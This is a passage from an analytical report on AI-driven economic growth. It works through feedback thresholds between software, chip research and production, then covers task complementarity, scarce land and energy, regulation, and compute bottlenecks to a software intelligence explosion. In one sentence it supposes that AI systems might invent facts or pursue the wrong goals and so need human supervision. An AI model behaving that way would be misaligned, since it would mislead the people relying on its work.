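For growth to accelerate, the product of the spillovers has to exceed the product of the diminishing returns. With λ = 1, an r of 1 for software means β_S = 1, and an r of 5 for chips means β_H = 0.2, so the threshold is 0.2. Spillovers of 0.5 in each direction are enough, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even though neither technology could accelerate on its own. A strong spillover in one direction may not be enough if the other is weak. If u were 1 and v only 0.1, their product would be 0.1 and growth would slow down.

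### From two sectors to many

With four or five sectors there are too many routes to follow one at a time. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, an earlier set of slides on the model, collect all the elasticities in a matrix, a table with one row and one column for each sector. Each entry gives the percentage rise in the flow of improvements in the row's sector when the column's sector is 1% more advanced. For software and chips with spillovers of 0.5, the matrix is

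| | 1% better software | 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| New software ideas | 0% | 0.5% |
| New chip ideas | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The entries on the diagonal are 1−β, as in the idea production function.

Some mix of software and chip improvements raises the flows of new software and chip ideas in the same ratio as the improvements themselves. Suppose software is 0.48% better and chips are 1% better. From the table, the flow of new software ideas rises by 0.5% and the flow of new chip ideas by 1.04%. Each flow's percentage rise is about 1.04 times that of the corresponding stock, and this factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix (own arithmetic).

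The largest eigenvalue plays the same role as the exponent p in the equation dA/dt = kA^p. Growth explodes if it is above one, because the flow of ideas then grows by a larger percentage than the stock, which raises the growth rate. The rule holds for any number of sectors and includes every indirect route by which an improvement in one sector feeds back into that sector. Burtsev's reproduction number for laboratories that learn from one another is an eigenvalue for the same reason.

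### AI labour and the rest of the economy

The version of the model with AI has three kinds of research. One improves software, another improves the quality of chips, and general research raises total factor productivity, A, in the rest of the economy. A fourth sector produces goods, including machines and chips. What connects them is AI labour, the amount of work that AI can do:

AI labour = number of chips × quality of each chip × software efficiency

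Doubling any of the three doubles the AI workforce. In each sector, AI does a share f of the tasks that workers used to do, and people do the rest. Tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form (θ = 1), so 1% more AI labour raises a sector's total effective labour by f%. The elasticity of effective labour with respect to AI labour, η, therefore equals the automation share f.

In this model, software progress lets each chip run more AI workers but gives them no new abilities. Ord therefore says the model describes an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, rather than an "intelligence explosion". He regards the model as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more capable if that were more productive. The derivation of the condition holds the automation shares fixed.

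A 1% rise in AI labour has effects that lead to more AI labour. It raises effective labour in software research by f_S per cent, which improves software by f_S × r_S per cent before the growing difficulty of finding ideas cancels the extra effort. Chip quality likewise improves by f_H × r_H per cent.

In production, effective labour rises by f_Y per cent. Labour's share is 1−α, so output at first rises by only (1−α) f_Y per cent, but people save part of the extra output and build machines with it. Once the stock of machines has grown to match, output is f_Y per cent higher. General research raises A by f_A × r_A per cent, which raises output by f_A × r_A/(1−α) per cent after the same build-up of machines. People spend a constant fraction of output on chips, so the number of chips rises by the same percentage as output.

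AI labour is a product of chips, quality and software, so for small changes these percentages add up. Growth accelerates if 1% more AI labour leads to more than another 1%:

f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/(1−α) > 1

Davidson and colleagues call the two middle terms the technological feedback loop, in which research makes AI labour more efficient. The other two make up the economic loop, in which higher output pays for more chips. The term f_Y has no r beside it because building more machines and chips to a known design takes no new discoveries. If r_S and r_H were zero, the formula would reduce to the one-sector condition, except that it leaves out the instruments and computers laboratories already buy.

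Because the terms are added together, no single loop has to be able to sustain itself, and an economy can cross the threshold with four feedbacks of 0.3 each. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies the same rule to loops through software, chip technology and chip production when AI does all the work.

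### The thresholds

The paper's values are 1 for r_S, 5 for r_H, 0.32 for r_A and 0.4 for α. Dividing 0.32 by 0.6 gives 0.53, so the condition becomes

f_S + 5 f_H + 0.53 f_A + f_Y > 1

The first, second, third and fifth thresholds in the table come from Davidson and colleagues' model at these values. The rest are this report's own calculations from the same condition.

| Where AI does an equal share of the work | Sum of the weights | Share needed |
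|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.53 | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 6 | 17% |
| Chip research only | 5 | 20% |
| Everywhere except chip research | 2.53 | 40% |
| Software research only | 1 | about 100% |
| Production only | 1 | about 100% |
| General research only | 0.53 | impossible |

Automating a given share of chip research tasks moves the economy five times as far towards the threshold as automating the same share of production, and about ten times as far as automating the same share of general research. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, gives a factor of ten for chips compared with final goods, but in the paper's condition that factor applies to chips compared with general research.

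Chips matter so much because each doubling of their density has required few extra people. In *Will AI transform economic growth?*, a podcast episode on the paper, Phillips and Korinek (2026) say that keeping up Moore's law takes about 8% more scientists each year. If density doubles every two years, that gives an r of about 4.5 (own arithmetic).

Software has a much weaker effect than its prominence in public discussion suggests. At r_S = 1, fully automating software research brings the economy exactly to the threshold, so a small contribution from anywhere else pushes it past. With all software research and 5% of the work in the other three sectors automated, the sum is 1.33 (own arithmetic). In the paper's simulation of this combination, the equations reach infinity within six years.

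Trammell and Korinek were unsure whether automating research alone would transform growth. In the network model, if AI did all three kinds of research but no production, the sum would be 6.53, far above the threshold of one. Most of the disagreement comes from the chip sector, which a model with only one kind of research averages together with the other sectors. Without the 5 that chips contribute, the sum would be 1.53, and a software r of 0.4 would then bring it below one.

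### Why 8% doubles growth and 13% ends steady growth

Below the threshold, growth settles at a steady rate that depends on how fast the human population grows, as in any semi-endogenous model. Each increase in AI labour leads to another, smaller one. If AI does 8% of the work everywhere, a 1% increase in AI labour eventually leads to another 0.60%, which leads to another 0.36%, and so on. These increases add up to about 2.5%, so the loops multiply the effect of population growth by 2.5. But people do only 92% of the work, which reduces their direct contribution by 8%, so steady growth ends up 2.3 times as fast as without AI.

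For any equal share f, the multiplier is

(1−f) / (1 − 7.53 f)

| Share of work done by AI | Steady growth compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 times |
| 8% | 2.3 times |
| 10% | 3.6 times |
| 12% | 9 times |
| 13% | 42 times |
| 13.3% or more | no steady rate |

These figures are our own calculations from the model's equations. Growth doubles at about 7% automation, slightly below the 8% that Davidson and colleagues give in their column, but the pattern is the same. The first 8 percentage points of automation add a little more than one times the normal growth rate, and the next 4 add almost seven times that rate. At 13.3%, each effect is as large as the one before, so their sum is no longer finite and growth accelerates even with a constant population.

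Growth would take a long time to reach the large multipliers near the threshold. At 13%, each effect is 98% as large as the one before, so hundreds of them have to pass through laboratories and chip factories before growth comes close to 42 times its old rate. Acceleration is equally slow just above the threshold, where output may take many decades to diverge, according to the column. Economies at 12% and 14% would therefore look much alike for a long time.

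### How much of the result depends on chips?

Two thirds of the total weight of 7.53 comes from the single estimate for chips. Luk, an economist at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, makes this his first objection in *Discussion of “Is automating AI research enough for a growth explosion?”* (2025), which responds to an early version of that paper. He argues that research input is hard to measure and that r may not stay the same. If r_H were 2, the weights would add up to 1 + 2 + 0.53 + 1 = 4.53, and the threshold for equal automation would be 1/4.53, or about 22%.

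The table extends this test to other values (own arithmetic, with r_A at 0.32 throughout).

| r_S | r_H | Everywhere | Software and chip research | Chip research only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 14% | 18% | 20% |
| 2 | 5 | 12% | 14% | 20% |
| 1 | 3 | 18% | 25% | 33% |
| 1 | 2 | 22% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 67% | 100% |

Whether r for software is above or below one is disputed. The answer hardly changes the first column, though it determines whether software could accelerate alone. The estimate for general research, r_A, matters even less. If it were zero, the threshold would rise only from 13% to 14%. A low r for chips would make the result much weaker.

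Besides human thinking, chip research uses laboratories, test factories and expensive equipment, which AI cannot replace by thinking. Forethought assumes that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research, which lowers r_H from 5 to 3. It then doubles r_H to about 6, because better chips also let developers train more capable AI, and reduces it to about 4, because the easiest improvements will be gone. The r_H values of 3, 6 and 4 give thresholds of 18%, 12% and 15% respectively (own arithmetic). The doubling is the least secure step, since the 2026 model counts only the quantity of AI labour, not its capability.

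Physical limits could lower r_H further. In their slides, Davidson and colleagues see no sign that returns have fallen over the history of Moore's law, but steady returns in the past don't show how much room for improvement is left. Forethought notes that experts think current chipmaking methods are approaching fundamental limits, though it still thinks r_H will probably stay well above 1.

The historical estimate of r_H may also be too high because economists counted only human researchers. Engineers have long used computers to lay out and simulate circuits, so better chips were already helping to design chips. If computers did 10% of chip research over the period, and their usefulness rose in proportion to chip quality, then total research input grew faster than the number of researchers and the true r_H would be about 3.6. If computers did 20% of the research, r_H would be 2.8, and the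 threshold for equal automation would be about 19% (own arithmetic). This correction is speculative because nobody knows what share of the research computers did, but it can only lower r_H.

All the values of r could also be wrong in the same direction. The condition applies the returns measured for human researchers to AI, whose returns could be higher or lower, as the previous section explained. The threshold would be 23% if all three values were half as large, and 7% if they were twice as large (own arithmetic).

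### What if AI labour is scarce?

The condition assumes that AI takes over every task it can do, which requires enough chips. Without enough chips, people keep doing some of those tasks, as in Korinek and Suh's economy with too few machines. Tadepalli derives the same result for an AI laboratory.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips to do the work of 10 more. Even if AI could do 20% of the tasks, it would supply only 10/110, or 9%, of the laboratory's effective labour, so η would be 9%. Making AI capable of more tasks would not raise η unless the laboratory also had more chips. If η were 9% in every sector, the sum in the explosion condition would be about 0.68, well short of one (own arithmetic).

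For AI to supply 13.3% of effective labour, AI labour must equal about 15% of human labour. That is easy to imagine in research, since the Nvidia chips of early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers with brain-like software. But the world has more than 3.5 billion workers, so the whole economy would need over 500 million virtual workers. With their number doubling every ten months, reaching that would take nearly five years, even if every chip ran AI workers (own arithmetic). The 17% threshold for software and chip research therefore seems more relevant in the near term than the 13% threshold for the whole economy.

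This kind of scarcity delays the crossing but does not prevent it as long as AI labour keeps growing faster than human labour. Chips also take time to build. The model leaves out construction times and the cost of adjusting the capital stock, among other things, according to the accompanying slides.

### What if tasks are hard to replace?

The assumption that θ = 1 is more serious. It keeps η constant however abundant AI labour becomes. If θ is 0.5 and AI can do 13.3% of a sector's tasks, η is also 13.3% when there is just enough AI labour to take over all of those tasks. But η falls to 7% after AI labour doubles and to 1.5% after it grows tenfold (own arithmetic from the standard formula), because the extra AI labour goes into tasks that no longer limit the sector's output. An economy could therefore cross the 13% threshold, speed up for a while and drop back below it without any change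 in r or f.

Davidson and colleagues give two reasons in their slides to expect less trouble in AI research. Algorithms that need half the computing power allow twice as many experiments on the same chips, and a 2024 paper by Aum and Shin finds that software replaces labour fairly easily. Both points concern software more than the factories and power stations that the economic loop depends on. The 2026 paper also shows that the acceleration can continue with θ below one if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. In that case the condition is on the speed of automation, and the 13% figure no longer applies.

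A scarce natural resource has much less effect as long as θ is one. Suppose land and minerals make up 10% of production and labour's share falls from 60% to 50%. The weight on f_Y falls from 1 to 0.83, and the threshold rises only from 13.3% to 13.6%. But fully automated production could no longer sustain growth alone, because the weight is below one. If a fixed input also made up 10% of every kind of research, the threshold would be about 15% (own arithmetic).

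### Why didn't earlier automation do this?

Machines have taken over far more than 13% of the tasks people did in 1800, yet growth has not exploded. The slides raise this objection using the example of tractors, which added to the old feedback loop in which more food led to more people, and more people to more ideas. They first answer that perhaps mechanisation did put the economy on the path to an explosion. They add that the returns to research were lower than in software and chips, and that other limits may apply.

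The condition itself gives a clearer answer. Mechanisation raised f_Y but left the shares for research near zero, because tractors can plough but can't do research. Even at f_Y = 0.9, the sum is only 0.9. This explanation is weaker for computers, which have helped with chip design and other research for decades. Either their share of that research was small, or r_H is lower than the usual estimate, or tasks are harder to replace than the model assumes.

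Luk also asks how to reconcile the model with much lower forecasts, such as Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by a total of 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of jobs that AI affects by the fraction of tasks it can do in those jobs and the saving on each task. Korinek replies in the podcast that this reasonably described the AI of 2024 but left out later progress and all feedback from AI to further AI development.

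The two results conflict less than they seem to. If AI does 13% of production, 1% more AI labour immediately raises output by only 0.08% (own arithmetic). The rest of the effect in the network model comes from chips, software and machines that the economy builds afterwards. Both calculations therefore predict a small measured effect on productivity in the first few years, so finding one can't show whether the feedbacks sum to more or less than one.

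## Can tasks that stay human, or scarce resources, stop the acceleration?

The 13% threshold in the network model depends on tasks replacing each other fairly easily (θ = 1). Economists who doubt that growth will explode usually start by rejecting this assumption. They argue that tasks are complements, meaning that θ is below one and each task is worth more when the others are plentiful. They also argue that people will have to keep doing some tasks while AI labour becomes abundant in the rest. If so, more AI labour eventually adds almost nothing, because the human tasks limit output. This conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether they hold and how much growth could happen before the limit takes effect.

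### Slow sectors come to dominate spending

The argument dates back to 1967, when William Baumol observed that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, often shrink as a share of GDP, while the share of slower sectors rises. Economists call this "cost disease". Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

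Suppose people spend half their income on factory goods and half on care, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is θ = 0.5. Robots then make ten times as many factory goods, while the amount of care stays the same. The price of factory goods falls by a factor of 100 relative to the price of care, so their share of spending falls from 50% to 9%. A 1% increase in factory goods then raises total output by only 0.09%, compared with 0.5% before the change (own arithmetic).

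Automating more kinds of work has the opposite effect, because it adds new goods to the automated part of the economy. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year until they do nearly all of them. Automated goods still make up only about a third of GDP, and workers earn about two thirds of all income. Growth is steady throughout the later years, even though people do fewer and fewer of the tasks.

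### What smarter machines are worth to a laboratory

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) applies the same reasoning to research. In its model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between researchers and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A 1% improvement in the machines speeds up research by 1% multiplied by their share of the budget, so if the laboratory spends 20% of its budget on machines, research speeds up by 0.2%.

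That share can't exceed the fraction of tasks that machines can do. It also shrinks as machines improve, because the laboratory can spend less on them and more on the people who do the other tasks. Suppose θ is 0.5, machines can do half the tasks, and they initially cost as much as people for the same work. If they become 100 times as cost-effective, research on the same budget becomes 3.3 times as fast. Free machines would make it only four times as fast. If machines could do 90% of the tasks, the same improvement would make research 28 times as fast, and free machines would make it 100 times as fast (own arithmetic from Jones's formula).

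The gains are smaller when AI improves at some tasks but not others. If AI becomes 10,000 times as productive at half of its tasks and doesn't improve at the other half, its average productivity in the model rises only about fourfold (own arithmetic). In cancer research, AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, helps with one step in designing a drug, but researchers still have to find a compound that works without too many side effects and test it in cells, animals and people.

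Jones takes the research budget and the prices of labour and machines as given, which he considers a reasonable start because research is only about 3% of the economy. This makes the result easy to apply to a single laboratory, but it leaves out the feedback in which faster research increases the budget for further research.

### How the feedback weakens

In the network model, that feedback depends on η, the percentage by which effective labour rises when AI labour rises 1%. At θ = 1, η is simply the share of tasks that AI does. For other values of θ, the formula is

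η = 1 / (1 + x^(1/θ) (C/L)^((1−θ)/θ))

Here x is the ratio of human to automated tasks, C is AI labour and L is human labour. The formula applies once there is enough AI labour to do every task that AI can do. When θ is below one, automating more tasks lowers x and raises η, while adding more AI labour raises C/L and lowers η.

At θ = 0.5, the formula becomes 1/(1 + x² C/L). If AI does half the tasks, x is 1. η is then 0.5 when there is as much AI labour as human labour, and falls to 1/11, or 0.09, when there is ten times as much AI labour as human labour, the same as for the factory goods. But if AI can do 90% of the tasks by then, x is 1/9 and η is 0.89.

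The result depends heavily on θ. With half the tasks automated and ten times as much AI labour as human labour, η would be 0.36 at θ = 0.8 but only 0.01 at θ = ⅓ (own arithmetic). Nobody has measured θ well for research tasks, so economists mostly rely on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in production. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, and *Explosive growth from AI automation* cites 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States.

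These estimates may be too high as measures of θ. When machines get cheaper, companies use more of them in tasks that are already automated and also automate new tasks. An estimate that includes both responses makes individual tasks look easier to replace than they are. The premise that θ is below one is therefore fairly well supported for the economy as a whole, but less certain for research.

### Can automation keep up?

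Davidson and colleagues reply that the acceleration can continue if each 1% rise in C/L automates at least (1−θ)% of the remaining human tasks. At θ = 0.5, that is at least 0.5% of them.

In the formula, η stays constant if x (C/L)^(1−θ) stays constant, so x has to fall by (1−θ)% whenever C/L rises 1%. Automating (1−θ)% of the remaining tasks is always enough, and slightly more than enough while people still do many tasks, because x also falls when the number of automated tasks rises. Keeping η constant only preserves the existing feedback, so it doesn't help if η is too low for acceleration at the start.

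Aghion and colleagues had already derived the same equation as the condition for capital's share of income to stay constant. They simulate an economy that meets this condition for 150 years while other technology improves 2% a year. Growth keeps speeding up throughout, even though capital's share never changes, so a stable capital share doesn't guarantee stable growth.

The required speed could be very high. At the growth rates used earlier, 3.3-fold a year for chips and threefold for software efficiency, AI labour would increase about tenfold a year. The table shows how many tasks AI would need to be able to do if AI labour initially equalled human labour and θ were 0.5 (own arithmetic). The last column uses the 13.3% threshold for η from the network model.

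| Year | AI labour relative to human labour | Automation needed to keep η at 50% | Automation needed to keep η above 13.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 28% |
| 1 | 10 | 76% | 55% |
| 2 | 100 | 91% | 80% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 97% | 93% |

There is some historical evidence that automation keeps up. Capital's fairly stable share of income in the twentieth century suggests that machines took over new tasks at about the required speed. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. That figure is preliminary and depends on asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks companies automated and when, a measurement Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

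However, the required speed of automation used to be much lower. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If capital per worker also grew 2% a year, C/L grew about 5% a year, so automating 2.5% of the remaining tasks each year was enough. If AI labour grows tenfold a year, the ratio of human to automated tasks would have to fall by 68% a year (own arithmetic). The historical record is weak evidence on whether that is possible. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation speeds itself up, but growth still accelerates only slowly if AI follows the historical pattern.

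The speed also depends on how much harder the last tasks are to automate than the first. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, the computer scientists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu report that AI that can do everything would plausibly need at most about ten orders of magnitude more training compute than AI that noticeably affects the economy. They consider 30 to 40 years the longest plausible time for that increase.

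Suppose AI can do half of all tasks, and each of the next five tenfold increases in computing power lets it do another 10%. Suppose AI labour also grows tenfold each time. By the table, the feedback is still above the threshold after the first increase but below it after the second. It stays below until AI can do the last tasks, and then returns at full strength. If the remaining tasks needed only half as many tenfold increases, the feedback would never fall below the threshold (own arithmetic).

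Growth doesn't have to slow down while the feedback is weak. In the example with five increases, the limit on effective labour rises from 4 times the human workforce to 6, 11, 25 and 100 times before it disappears. Each step is a larger percentage gain than the last, because the same people concentrate on fewer tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly find that when automation proceeds at a steady pace, most of the growth comes near the end. But this growth comes from AI learning to do new tasks, and adding AI labour alone would barely increase it.

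### When some tasks always need people

If AI can never do certain tasks, the reply by Davidson and colleagues eventually fails. The ratio x can't fall below some minimum, while C/L keeps rising, so η falls towards zero no matter how small the human share is. Growth then returns to a rate that depends on the human population.

The human share of tasks does determine how far the economy gets before the acceleration stops. If people keep a share h of the tasks, AI can multiply effective labour by at most h^(−1/(1−θ)). At θ = 0.5, that is 16-fold if people keep a quarter of the tasks, 100-fold if they keep a tenth and 10,000-fold if they keep a hundredth. These figures assume that everyone moves to the remaining tasks. If nobody moved, the limits would be 4, 10 and 100 (own arithmetic). The difference matters for research, because few people could quickly learn to do the research tasks that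 AI did worst.

The table compares an acceleration that never starts with one that starts and fades, in an economy where AI can do the same share of tasks in every sector and that share never grows. It again uses θ = 0.5 and the threshold of 13.3% for η (own calculations).

| Share of tasks AI can do | Feedback is too weak once AI labour exceeds | Highest possible rise in effective labour |
|---|---|---|
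| 10% | always too weak | 1.2-fold |
| 20% | 0.4 times human labour | 1.6-fold |
| 50% | 6.5 times human labour | 4-fold |
| 90% | 530 times human labour | 100-fold |
| 99% | 64,000 times human labour | 10,000-fold |

In the first row, growth never becomes self-sustaining. In the others, it accelerates until effective labour reaches 87% of its limit. Human tasks therefore restrict how far the acceleration goes much more than whether it begins. This is partly because the estimate of r for chips is high. If r for chips were 1 instead of 5, the threshold for η would be 28%, and the acceleration would end at 72% of the limit (own arithmetic).

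The same thing can happen inside AI development. Cunningham and colleagues call it a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the computing cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%, but making it a hundred times as efficient cuts it by only 49.5% (own arithmetic). Some improvements also have low limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check, so a few months of rapid progress in such areas would be weak evidence of a lasting acceleration.

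It is hard to predict how many tasks will stay human. People might always prefer a human therapist or teacher, just as they still watch human chess players although computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu think such preferences cover perhaps 5% to 10% of current tasks. With θ = 0.7, output could then rise by a factor of several thousand or more. That figure depends on a fairly high θ. At θ = 0.45, near the estimate Jones and Tonetti cite, output could rise at most about 66-fold if people kept 10% of tasks (own arithmetic).

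A 66-fold rise in output within 16 years would still mean average growth of 30% a year, the level that Erdil and Besiroglu define as explosive. Spread over a century, the same rise would mean about 4.3% a year (own arithmetic). A fixed set of human tasks therefore rules out explosive growth only if the set is large or automation is slow.

Unreliable AI could leave more tasks to people. If AI systems invent facts or pursue the wrong goals, people will have to supervise work that AI could otherwise do alone. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this could plausibly prevent explosive growth if it left 25% of tasks to people and θ were about a third, because output could then rise only about eightfold. They consider both numbers pessimistic.

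### Land, energy and materials

An economy that automated every task would still need land, energy and minerals. If land accounts for 10% of production, θ is one and technology doesn't improve, each round of reinvestment increases the stock of machines by a smaller percentage than the last. A stock that initially grows 30% a year would grow only about 19% a year once it is 100 times as large (own arithmetic, ignoring wear).

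Better technology can compensate for a limited supply of land and other fixed inputs. In a fully automated economy, growth accelerates if r plus the share of production that comes from reproducible inputs is above one. Erdil and Besiroglu use an r of 0.32, so reproducible inputs have to account for more than 68% of production. Fixed inputs would need to account for at least 32% to prevent acceleration.

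This calculation is too optimistic if land and minerals are hard to replace. At θ = 0.5, land's share of income would rise from 10% to 53% once machines and AI workers were ten times as plentiful. Output could never exceed ten times its original level without more land or better ways of using it (own arithmetic). A scarce resource that is this hard to replace would limit growth in the same way as a task that AI can never do.

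Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the economy is still far from the limits of land and energy. They estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy that people use, and that built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. If output grew in proportion to built-up land, it could rise about 67-fold, enough for 16 years of 30% growth (own arithmetic). This suggests that a shortage of land would eventually stop explosive growth but wouldn't keep it from starting. The 67-fold limit is generous, because the remaining habitable land includes farms and forests, and land would become expensive long before people had built on all of it. More efficient use of land would raise the limit.

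The time it takes to build things may limit growth before the total supply of energy or land does. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China sustained growth of around 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%, so explosive growth requires only twice the best rate on record. The comparison is somewhat too favourable, because China could buy machines and copy methods from richer countries, which the world as a whole can't do. Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate that construction delays prevent explosive growth only if investment adjusts much more slowly than the economy grows.

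Growth has become about thirty times as fast since agriculture began, and Erdil and Besiroglu count slower population growth as the only new limit in that time. From this, a simple statistical rule gives a rough estimate of a 40% chance that another limit appears before growth rises another tenfold. A single past case is very little evidence, and they think the true probability is substantially lower.

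### Regulation

Governments could also stop the acceleration deliberately. They could restrict large training runs, limit the data developers may use, or require people to do certain jobs in courts and hospitals. In the network model at θ = 1, automated research could still accelerate growth even if all ordinary production stayed human, but restrictions on chip and software research would directly weaken the strongest feedbacks.

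Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is more likely to delay explosive growth than to prevent it. The potential gains give governments strong reasons to allow AI, and the military advantages make a lasting global agreement difficult. Enforcement also becomes harder as training gets cheaper. They expect something like nuclear arms control, which has limited the spread of weapons but not stopped it. They also cite England, which banned exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers evaded the bans, and by the 1840s the government had repealed them.

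The English example supports only part of the argument. England was trying to keep its technology from other countries, whereas a government that regulates AI can also restrict its use at home, where it has much more control. A few countries with most of the world's chip factories and data centres could slow the feedback considerably without controlling every user, but they would have to maintain their restrictions for decades to prevent the acceleration altogether.

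In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu rated each of nine objections as "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to block explosive growth. They took regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation and unreliable AI more seriously than physical limits or a preference for human workers. They still put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even, assuming AI becomes able to do most or all human work. Several objections could hold at once, because human supervision, consumer preferences and legal restrictions all matter more if θ is low.

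## Could AI software research accelerate on its own, with a fixed stock of chips?

Construction times, scarce land and jobs that people still do could slow an economy-wide acceleration, but they hardly affect research on AI software. Developers can change software within weeks, while a chip factory takes years to build. If software research could accelerate on the chips that laboratories already own, AI could improve greatly before the rest of the economy could respond. Governments would also get less warning, because many proposals for regulating AI rely on tracking chips or rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute.

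To study whether software research could accelerate on its own, researchers assume that the stock of chips is fixed, although it is actually growing fast. Steady growth in chips speeds up software progress but does not change the condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

### The condition when AI does all the research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts from AI systems that can do every task in AI research. Research input is then the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, which is software efficiency, A, times the number of chips, N. Putting this into the idea production function gives the growth rate of software:

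g_A = δ N^λ A^(λ−β)

With N fixed, growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, that is, if r > 1. This matches the earlier result that AI's share of research must exceed 1/r, with that share set to 100%.

Forethought illustrates the condition with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the second takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

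If each doubling requires only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125, … months. These times add up to eight months, at which point the equation reaches infinity. The value of r is 0.63 in the slowing case and 1.71 in the accelerating one (own arithmetic). At r = 1, each doubling requires exactly twice as many papers as the last, so every doubling takes two months.

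Progress could be fast for a while even if r is below one, because the computing power used to train an AI system can then run very many copies of it. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would become about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year.

### How Forethought estimated r

Forethought uses many of the estimates described earlier for chess, computer vision and other software, and adds a rough one for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4. This is weak evidence, because few programmers work on improving algorithms.

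The report then adjusts these figures by judgement. It raises r by up to a factor of two because most of the data leave out improvements made after the main training, such as better prompts and tools, and by up to another factor of two because software progress also gives AI new abilities. This gives a range of about 1 to 4, which the report lowers to about 0.5 to 2 because some past progress may have come from growing computing power.

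Forethought concludes that acceleration is "at least decently likely" if nobody acts to prevent it, and its shorter note from the same month puts the chance at about 50%. The evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion. The final range runs from about half the threshold of 1 to about twice it, and each adjustment is also about a factor of two, so a different judgement about any of them could move the estimate across the threshold.

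The report also argues that the months it takes to train a large model will probably delay an acceleration but not prevent it, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, they could cut each run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain for a better model. Ord's argument about loop times implies that this works only if there is no minimum training time.

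### Can more thinking replace experiments?

The reduction for fixed computing power addresses the most serious objection in a single step. The objection is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Better software lets a laboratory run more AI researchers, but if their experiments don't also need less computing power, each researcher can run fewer of them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive what this means for the explosion condition. They model research as combining cognitive labour, from people or AI, with computing power for experiments. The result depends on θ, which here measures how easily cognitive labour replaces experimental compute.

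| θ between cognitive labour and experiments | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|
| above 1 | r > 1 |
| exactly 1 | r × cognitive labour's share of research > 1 |
| below 1 | β < 0 |

The middle condition applies the correction for computing power described earlier. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a two-thirds share for computing power, which means r has to exceed 3 (own arithmetic). The last condition requires ideas to become so much easier to find that even a fixed number of human researchers would make accelerating progress. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, and nothing in the history of AI suggests it.

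When θ is below one, a fixed stock of chips limits the speed of research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the maximum speed for a laboratory with unlimited AI researchers, assuming that cognitive labour and computing power have equal weight. The table converts the paper's values to θ.

| θ | Highest possible speed, compared with today |
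|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | no limit |

Progress slows once research nears its ceiling, because ideas keep getting harder to find and adding researchers no longer helps. One estimate of θ for American manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, it could never become more than about six times as fast on the same chips.

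Forethought finds such a low ceiling implausible. Unlimited researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and remove inefficiencies from every piece of code, none of which has a close equivalent in a factory. The manufacturing estimates also describe the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude.

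The note therefore puts θ most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, the shortage of chips would matter little until cognitive labour had grown more than a thousandfold. The note gives a 10% to 40% chance that software improves by the equivalent of 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. The objections to the manufacturing data are good, but the range proposed instead comes mainly from intuitions about how fast research could possibly go, so it is not a measurement either.

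### What laboratories' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure θ from the choices of four AI developers: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers between 2014 and 2024. If developers choose the cheapest mix of the two, each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing should lead them to use θ per cent more computing power per employee.

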